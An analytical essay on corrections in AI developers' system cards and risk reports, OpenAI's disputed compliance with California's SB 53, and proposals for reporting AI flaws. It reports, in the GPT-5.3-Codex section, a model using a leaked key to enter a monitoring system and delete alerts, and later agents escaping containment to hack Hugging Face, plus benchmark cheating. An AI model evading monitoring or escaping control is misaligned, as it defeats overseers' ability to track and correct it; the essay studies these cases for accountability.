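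The log has enough detail for a reader to question the method. For the team of agents, the new software flagged 11 answers. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked solutions blocked, and eight of the answers were still correct. For the single agent, Anthropic marked all three flagged answers wrong without a rerun. If a rerun would have produced correct answers at the same rate, about two of the three deserved credit, and 83.73% is slightly too low. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring setup for the single agent, so other results on the same chart may still include answers the model found by cheating.

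These changes are too small to affect a customer's decision, but the entry is still a good model for larger corrections. OpenAI's system card for Astra also has a changelog, but its September entry on HealthBench gives a misconfiguration as the cause and leaves out the old scores, so nobody can check it in the same way.

### Corrections about training

Anthropic made a more important correction to the Opus 4.5 card on 24 November 2025, the day it launched the model. The correction concerned ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Some of the puzzles are public, and others are "semi-private", which means developers are not supposed to train on them. Anthropic admitted that it had "incorrectly reported that we only trained on the public training set". It had in fact combined the public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them and trained on part of the reshuffled set.

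This affects what a score means, because a model can do well on puzzles it has seen in training without being good at new ones. On the same day, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with a chart of semi-private scores reported by the ARC Prize Foundation. The original chart may have given Opus 4.5 credit for puzzles it had trained on. Anthropic also wrote in the entry that "all reported numbers were from testing on a semi-private set", which contradicts the entry's description of the old chart. Anthropic may have meant only the numbers in the text, or only those that remained after the correction.

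An outsider could have noticed that the chart did not match the foundation's figures, but only Anthropic could have found the mistake about the training data.

The important entry that is easiest to miss, from 5 December, appears between a new link and a corrected caption. It records that Anthropic added a paragraph clarifying that it still did not train the model on its chain of thought. This is a new safety claim, because such training can make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Anthropic had already had to revise a similar statement about Opus 4 that autumn, after METR asked for details.

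Anthropic later found more problems of this kind. According to thezvi, it disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the grading process in some training episodes for several models, including 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. The estimates don't include Opus 4.5, so the December paragraph may be true. But anyone relying on that paragraph would want to know that, by its own account, Anthropic had repeatedly believed it had removed almost all such leaks, only to find more.

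### Changes to what Anthropic promised

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports for "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities". In the Opus 4.6 card, it first described the promise as covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February 2026 it added "frontier" to that description, saying this was "to accurately mirror the language of our commitment".

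The word "frontier" matters because a small, cheap model that overtook Opus 4.5 a year later might not count as a frontier model, but would have needed a report under the first description. A reader who saw only the two versions of the Opus 4.6 card could think that Anthropic had weakened a promise within days of making it. The log names the earlier card, so the reader can check that the promise was narrower from the start.

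But the corrected sentence still doesn't match the original promise, which covers only models that "clearly" exceed Opus 4.5. By leaving out that word, Anthropic again described its promise as slightly stronger than it was. Anthropic had made the promise to avoid "difficult calls about edge cases" over whether a model could do a researcher's job, but deciding which models are frontier models and which clearly exceed Opus 4.5 also takes difficult calls.

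Anthropic made a bigger change by revising its safety framework rather than editing a card. It explained in the Opus 4.8 card that, by May 2026, it had to publish a risk analysis only for a model "significantly more capable" than all those it had already analysed. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so this rule did not require an analysis, although the November promise in the Opus 4.5 card apparently would have. Anthropic included an update on alignment risk anyway. Still, someone holding the company to the Opus 4.5 card would not know to look in a later policy for the rule that replaced the promise.

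The Opus 4.8 card also records one such change in a better way. Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for AI that helps people develop new chemical or biological weapons, and it printed the old and new versions side by side. The old version covered systems that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, while the new one covers systems that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording clarified what it had always meant.

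The Next Web reports that, in August, Anthropic said its models might give relevant groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. A model that provides significant uplift seems as if it might have met the old threshold. Readers can debate this because they can see both texts and the company's reason for the change.

### The revised February rating

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether individuals or small groups could use its models to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible". In August, it reassessed the risk its models had posed in February as "low". It wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data.

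Anthropic had corrected a published risk rating before, when the rating in the summary of its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 didn't match the one in the body. That was a drafting error, whereas in February the assessment itself had missed something.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logging of anything those filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access through the platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often too weakly to stop even someone with basic scientific training who wanted a biological weapon.

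The February report had listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" as one of Anthropic's protections. Exempt users were those whom the filters did not block. The contractors were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them. The statement was therefore false as a description of everyone the filters didn't cover, and the new information contradicts it more directly than it contradicts the words "very low".

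Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages from the affected period. According to The Next Web, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to test models with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that little or no harm resulted, though the search could have missed something. It doesn't justify the February rating, because that rating was about what could have happened.

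The correction is easy to confuse with another change from "very low" to "low" in the same report, Anthropic's increase in the misalignment rating. The misalignment change applied to the present, and Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Most news coverage led with the misalignment rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, called the change to the February rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

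A third rating also seems to have changed. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February, but the same commentary states that it "stays" at "low", and thezvi also gives the August rating as "low". Anthropic may have raised the rating in August or in one of the system cards it published in between, which can update the latest risk report. Neither commentator points out the difference, although both clearly studied the report closely. A list of each rating's history would make such a change easy to notice.

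### Who found the gap, and whether the old report warns readers

None of these three accounts identifies who discovered that the filters were off. In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a different problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to models. Anthropic closed the filter gap the same month. It may have found the gap while investigating the tip, but this is only a guess.

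If the tip led to the discovery, reports from outside can expose errors even in parts of a company that outsiders can't see. If Anthropic's staff found the gap without the tip, the company's internal checks worked, though only after eleven months.

Anthropic presumably knew by the end of April that its February report had missed something important, but it didn't publish the new rating until 14 August, at least three and a half months later. It needed some of that time to review the conversations. During the review, it could have added a short warning to the February report before deciding on a new rating.

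A copy of that report from 26 February has no changelog. Anthropic may have revised it since. METR's review found a miscounted survey answer, and METR expected changes to the public version afterward. It isn't clear whether the February report now includes a warning about the weapons rating. If it doesn't, a reader who follows an old link will still find "very low but not negligible" on page 10. The correction is in section 4.6.1 of a later 186-page report, and section 4.5.8.2.2 explains the gap.

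Anthropic could prevent this by adding a one-sentence note next to the February rating. It did something similar when it published its sabotage report for Opus 4.6, adding a dated note with a link at the end of the relevant paragraph in the system card.

It may also need to reconsider other ratings. The Next Web reports that after the discovery, Anthropic thought it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. That conclusion is sensible, and it applies to every earlier statement that assumed the company's safeguards were running everywhere.

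### What the changelogs leave out

| Correction | Old version in the log? | New version in the log? | Reason for the error or edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4: cheating test, September 2025 | No | No | No |
| Opus 4.5: ARC-AGI-1 training data, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.5: chain-of-thought claim, December 2025 | No earlier text | Summary only | "Clarifies" |
| Opus 4.6: wording of a promise, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
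| Opus 4.6: BrowseComp scores, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8: token limit, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these entries identifies who noticed the problem or whether that person worked at Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how often their complaints lead to corrections. People who report errors get no public credit, and the log omits any complaints that Anthropic rejected.

For its August risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the misalignment assessment left out or misrepresented anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic printed these criticisms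 and called them fair, but said it hadn't had time to address them more fully.

That review shows who objected, what the objection was and how Anthropic responded, which is more than any of the changelogs show. The reviewer was hardly independent, since Anthropic had trained it and the report was partly about the reviewer's own behaviour. But Anthropic could use the same format for objections from people.

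The changelogs also don't link to earlier versions of the cards. Anthropic stores many of its documents at web addresses containing long strings of characters, so an old file may remain online at its old address after a new one replaces it, but a reader would need to have kept the link to find it. Readers most need the old copies when the log omits the original figures, as it did for the cheating test.

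### Checking a changelog from outside

Outside trackers can check whether a company has recorded its edits. ConductAtlas monitors the published policies of hundreds of online platforms. Its *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) records that the card changed between copies saved on 8 and 14 July 2026. The newer copy had a changelog, with an entry dated 10 July about BrowseComp.

The dates are consistent with Anthropic's entry but don't confirm the exact day. Anthropic could have uploaded the new file at any time between the dates of the two copies, and ConductAtlas could have missed an intermediate version.

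The tracker is much less helpful on what changed. It counts 251 modified sentences, attributes many of the changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and reports "no apparent changes" to the safety findings. Yet the comparison page by ConductAtlas (2026) states that the two PDF files "cannot be text-compared". The count probably comes from imperfect text extraction. Adding a changelog moves the page breaks, which could make hundreds of unchanged sentences look different. An altered safety score would be easy to overlook among them.

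ConductAtlas also rated the update as low in severity because it did not affect consumers' rights. But the update was valuable to anyone who wanted to challenge Anthropic's score. The new entry described a way to reproduce the BrowseComp test through Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders no longer had to guess the setup.

The most useful thing ConductAtlas published may be a fingerprint of each file, a 64-character string calculated from its contents. Changing even one comma would change the string. Nobody can reconstruct the old card from its fingerprint, but anyone who saved a copy can use the fingerprint to prove that it is the version ConductAtlas saw on 8 July. They could then compare the two cards line by line to check for changes that Anthropic left out of the log.

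## The complaint that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. The two disagreed about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI had explained in the model's system card what it meant by that row.

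### What SB 53 requires

The law, SB 53, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models it runs internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can change them, but it must publish any materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification.

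The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. It covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third parties were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

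SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also banned from making such a statement about whether they follow their own frameworks. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it could apply to literally true wording, such as "we see no indication".

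The ban does not cover everything in a system card. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A wrong score on a mathematics benchmark would rarely be relevant to such a risk.

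A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The law's text has no such exception to the duty to comply with the framework, so a company that failed to comply because it honestly misread its own framework would not be excused, even if its statement that it had complied might be.

The state attorney general enforces the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exemption among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. A group like the Midas Project can publish an accusation, but must then persuade the attorney general to act.

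New York's RAISE Act will also make large developers publish a framework and follow it, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties, but only on the companies that sign it.

### The disputed row

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its "High" and "Critical" capability levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, describes the model as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious and called it "our first model that hits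 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

The framework's table has a row for High cybersecurity capability with three main columns.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Associated risk | More cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks" |
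| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse; "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment"; support for cyberdefence |

Misalignment here means the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

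The Midas Project read the safeguards column on its own and concluded that, because OpenAI had treated the model as High, the company needed the safeguards against misalignment before using the model widely internally. OpenAI read the safeguards column together with the risk column and concluded that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes the company as "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

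OpenAI wrote in the card that it monitored all internal use of its coding models through standard tools, but only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. Because it did not claim to have the safeguards, it had little defence if the Midas Project's reading was right.

### Testing the two readings

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The third column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI explains elsewhere that it chooses safeguards by first identifying how a risk could plausibly arise in a particular deployment. The only misalignment risk in this row involves long-range autonomy. A safeguard against a risk that a model cannot pose would be pointless, so it is reasonable to think OpenAI meant the condition to apply to the safeguards too.

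But OpenAI put the condition about long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, not in the threshold or the safeguard. It required the safeguard only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it could have added "if the model has long-range autonomy" there.

An appendix to the framework is stronger evidence against OpenAI's argument. It lists five ways to show that the safeguards against misalignment are good enough, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". To use it, the company would have to point to tests of long-range autonomy in which the model proved unable to act on its own. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement. If the requirement applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, as OpenAI argued, this option would be nearly useless, because High cybersecurity is the only High row in the table that requires safeguards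 against misalignment.

A second table in the framework, on less well understood capabilities, is harder to interpret. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any area. Taken literally, this would include models that are High only in biology. More likely, a model needs the report only if it has long-range autonomy as well as such a rating. OpenAI could cite this entry as evidence that it generally treated autonomy as a precondition for requiring misalignment safeguards. A critic could answer that OpenAI would then have had no need to list those safeguards again under cybersecurity, unless it meant to require them there regardless of autonomy.

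Outsiders with no stake in the later dispute had already read the row as the Midas Project did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The "probably" is some evidence that the text was unclear. After the release, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI conceded in the card that the wording could suggest that the safeguards were required regardless of the model's autonomy.

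The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, mainly because of the appendix, but OpenAI's is still possible and may well be what its staff meant. In practice, OpenAI could have avoided other safeguards under the Midas Project's reading by demonstrating that the model lacked autonomy, while under its own reading it did not have to do anything until there was evidence that the model had autonomy.

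### Did GPT-5.3-Codex lack long-range autonomy?

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. A proxy evaluation measures something related to the ability being assessed. The card names one, TerminalBench, which is a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI also admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no robust threshold for deciding when a model had it. Outsiders therefore could not identify a TerminalBench score that would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

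Other evidence in the same card suggests that the model had at least some of this ability. OpenAI had it attempt 15 simulated multi-step attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, succeeded in 8. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The model had 16 tries at each attack and needed to succeed only once, so the results don't show that it was reliable.

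In one of these exercises the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. OpenAI closed this loophole, but the model kept trying similar tricks, without success. OpenAI had told the model to attack the network, so this is not evidence of misalignment. But the ability to get around monitoring is what OpenAI warns about in the disputed row of its framework.

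The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also had early access. It found that the model was still making meaningful progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens.

Some results support OpenAI. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex multi-stage hacking scenarios, and the model solved none. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it, so it could hardly run a long attack without direction. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but the tasks were short and the testers had told it to commit sabotage.

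The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is weak evidence, because a model can rank first at this and still not do it well enough to be dangerous.

OpenAI had reasons to doubt that the model had long-range autonomy, but it had not shown that the model lacked it. It also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it went without the misalignment safeguards because it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework.

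### Whether a system card may reinterpret the framework

In a note near the end of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

A company has to interpret its framework, and publishing the interpretation is better than applying it silently. Critics could contest OpenAI's decision within days largely because the card included the note and disclosed the limits of the monitoring and the lack of good tests. The link with autonomy also predates the decision, since the April 2025 framework already contained the phrase "in conjunction with".

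A system card reports whether the model met the framework's requirements. If the company can also use the card to decide what a requirement means, it can choose the meaning after seeing which one its model passes. OpenAI released the note on the day the company first benefited from it. It could have clarified the wording earlier, since its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* card had predicted in November 2025 that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future".

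Under SB 53, a system card can count as a transparency report, but a company that materially changes its framework has to publish the modified framework itself, clearly and conspicuously, with a justification. If the note changed what OpenAI had to do, a few sentences in section 5.2.1.5 of the system card were not enough, and the company had until 7 March to publish the new version. If the note only explained what the disputed row of the framework had always required, OpenAI had no such duty.

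Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. The same reasoning would be fair for a safety framework, even though it isn't a contract. A developer could use a system card to announce how it interprets an unclear rule, but still follow the stricter interpretation for the model it is releasing and adopt the looser one only after amending the framework. This might delay a launch when the stricter interpretation is plainly a drafting mistake, but OpenAI's framework already allows an urgent review when a risk develops suddenly, and the company could create a similar process for drafting mistakes.

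The attorney general could also argue that the card's introduction was misleading. OpenAI wrote there that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only that would assume that OpenAI had activated all of them, including those against misalignment. OpenAI could reply that it had explained the exception in the same document. It would probably have a good claim to the good-faith exemption, because its reading was arguable and it had disclosed the weak points. The exemption would not cover the separate charge that OpenAI had failed to comply with the framework.

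### What happened after the complaint

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There is no public sign that it has taken action over GPT-5.3-Codex, but an investigation could be under way in private, so the lack of visible action doesn't mean the office has cleared OpenAI.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI has rewritten the row as it promised. In late July, Fortune still quoted the framework's Critical threshold in the April 2025 wording, so OpenAI had probably not replaced the whole document by then. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, but not necessarily an update.

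The dispute became much less theoretical by July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one, and that they had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now".

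In the attack, a model got past OpenAI's containment during internal use, which the disputed row was meant to prevent. Because GPT-5.3-Codex was an older model, the attack doesn't prove that it had the same ability five months earlier. OpenAI might have been better prepared if it had built the safeguards in February, but nobody can tell whether they would have stopped this attack.

The attack also started a second dispute over wording, this time about whether the models involved had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston thought the models appeared to meet the definition. But one part of it requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston conceded that the flaws used against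 Hugging Face might not qualify. Another part requires only that the model plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, so outsiders again had to interpret the framework without knowing how the company had applied it.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

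California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack rather than the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. The attorney general had opened a formal investigation of the attack while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it to pursue breaches of other statutes.

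The suit relies on OpenAI's public safety statements. The state alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and tested models in secure environments that they could not escape. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about a different model and a different safeguard.

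The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances instead of quoting them, and the original wording will matter. A single documented lapse would disprove a promise of "constant" oversight, and the state says that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If OpenAI promised only "appropriate" safeguards, both sides could call experts to argue about what was appropriate.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The list of 27 would be false only if OpenAI had presented it as complete, but it could mislead people about the scale of the problem either way. The public learned of the larger number because the attorney general, unlike the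 Midas Project, could demand answers.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

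The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations would match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But the state can also seek court orders to change OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits. A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had also used the Unfair Competition Law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over autonomous cyberattacks and similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders, not damages. If the court lets that case proceed, outside groups will have a way to challenge developers without waiting for the attorney general.

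### Does liability make developers write vaguer claims?

If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove specific commitments from it. There is some evidence that this has already happened. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking, that Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" just before SB 53 took effect. The document sets out levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it did not submit for compliance with the law.

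The timing supports the objection, but the detailed policy still existed, so the case doesn't show that the law made Anthropic's safety work less specific overall. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that policy's core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Anthropic blamed pressure from competitors who had made no such commitment. Anthropic would face that pressure even without SB 53.

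The fine is also small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. A company is more likely to worry about bad publicity, lawsuits under other laws and court orders that delay a product. The good-faith exemption should also reduce the incentive to be vague, since a developer that makes a precise and reasonable claim that turns out to be wrong has not broken the rule on statements. The exemption doesn't cover promises, so developers may still have a reason to keep those vague.

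Vague wording also causes problems for the developer. OpenAI had to defend its compliance in public because its wording could be read two ways. A clear statement that the safeguards applied only to autonomous models would have avoided the argument. A developer worried about liability may therefore write a clear commitment that promises very little, which would be easier to check than OpenAI's wording but would protect the public less.

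Specific promises are easier to enforce. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and that xAI argued the rule did not apply to coding models. Anyone could see the problem by comparing the two numbers. A later xAI model scored 49%. This suggests a drawback of fixed limits, since a company can aim to pass narrowly without making its model much more honest.

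By comparison, Google promised to evaluate any update that brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied. Most people would call that increase material, but Google's framework sets no numerical threshold that would prove it.

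Lawmakers could respond by requiring specific claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls for a federal law that would let agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an expert body writes the rules, a regulator oversees that body, and no company writes the standards for its own audit. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, defends SB 53's open-ended approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

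Ball's objection is convincing against a law that fixes a particular benchmark or score, which could be obsolete within a year. It is much weaker against a law that requires companies to define their own claims properly, as Texas required of Pieces in a settlement over its hallucination rate. A state could require any developer that skips a safeguard because a model lacks some ability to name the test it used, the result that would have shown the ability, and the result it got. OpenAI could not have met that requirement in February, because it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It would have had to add the safeguards or delay using the model widely inside the company.

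Developers would sometimes choose an easy test, and a rule about the form of a claim cannot stop them. But outsiders could then challenge that choice, which would be more useful than arguing about whether a condition in the second column of a table also applies to the third. Someone would still have to settle the dispute, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to do so before a model's release.

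## Proposals for filing, judging and recording challenges

Researchers have designed parts of a process for settling disputes like the one over OpenAI's framework, including a common form for reporting flaws, a card for recording a specific doubt about a safety argument, and a publication record that keeps old versions and corrections. The best working example of how to judge challenges is the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which has rules for disputed entries. None of these covers the whole process for a model card.

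### Filing a challenge

In 2025, someone who found a flaw in an AI model could email the developer and perhaps never hear back, or embarrass the company on social media. Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that neither approach ensures a fix. Longpre and 33 co-authors called for a standard report, legal protection for researchers and a central office to pass on reports.

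In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose that a report include the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the reporter should also estimate how often relevant prompts produce it, much as the DEF CON judges required.

Researchers need legal protection because a developer's terms of service may ban reverse engineering or automatic data collection. Someone who runs a few hundred prompts through a script to check a published error rate could break such terms. Under the proposal, a developer would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken its rules for testing. The promise would be voluntary. Because the developer would also write the rules, the promise would protect researchers only if those rules allowed serious testing.

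The central office, a "Disclosure Coordination Center", would send each report to everyone the flaw affects, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. It would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret. Most claims in a system card concern only one company's models, so sending reports to other developers matters less for them. But a faulty benchmark could undermine the cards of every developer that used it.

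*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned part of the proposal into working software. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms had a field for the model's name but no standard fields for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, details that developers said they needed. The team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

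FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter gets directions to the appropriate authorities and cannot submit the material, because even possessing it may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

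The software then produces a machine-readable file and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should get it, though the reporter makes the final choice. Longpre and colleagues describe automatic delivery to dozens of organisations, but this was not yet working at the launch on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says the demo could produce a report and a list of recipients, but delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. There is no evidence yet on whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

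FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But it therefore cannot show the public what happened to a report, so a developer can ignore one as easily as an email.

The form is also better suited to reporting a model's bad behaviour than a false or badly supported sentence. For example, the badly worded answer that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey had harmed nobody, and no attacker could use it. A form for challenging claims would need fields for the exact sentence, the observation or argument against it, and the version of the document. FLARE-AI is open source, so anyone could add these fields.

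### Recording a specific doubt

A challenge also has to be specific enough for the developer to answer. Engineers have the same problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system, such as a drone or a medical device, is safe to use. They call a reason to doubt such an argument a "defeater" and often phrase it as an exception, as in "the drone can fly safely in the current wind unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up."

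Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found no agreed way of documenting defeaters. Some defeaters were so vague that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They designed a card, inspired partly by model cards, that records the claim in doubt, the reason for the doubt and the assumptions behind it. The card also records how serious the problem is, when and where it occurs, what anyone has done about it, and the expertise, but not the names, of the people who took part in the analysis. Each card has a version number, a date and a status, such as "open", "mitigated" or "residual".

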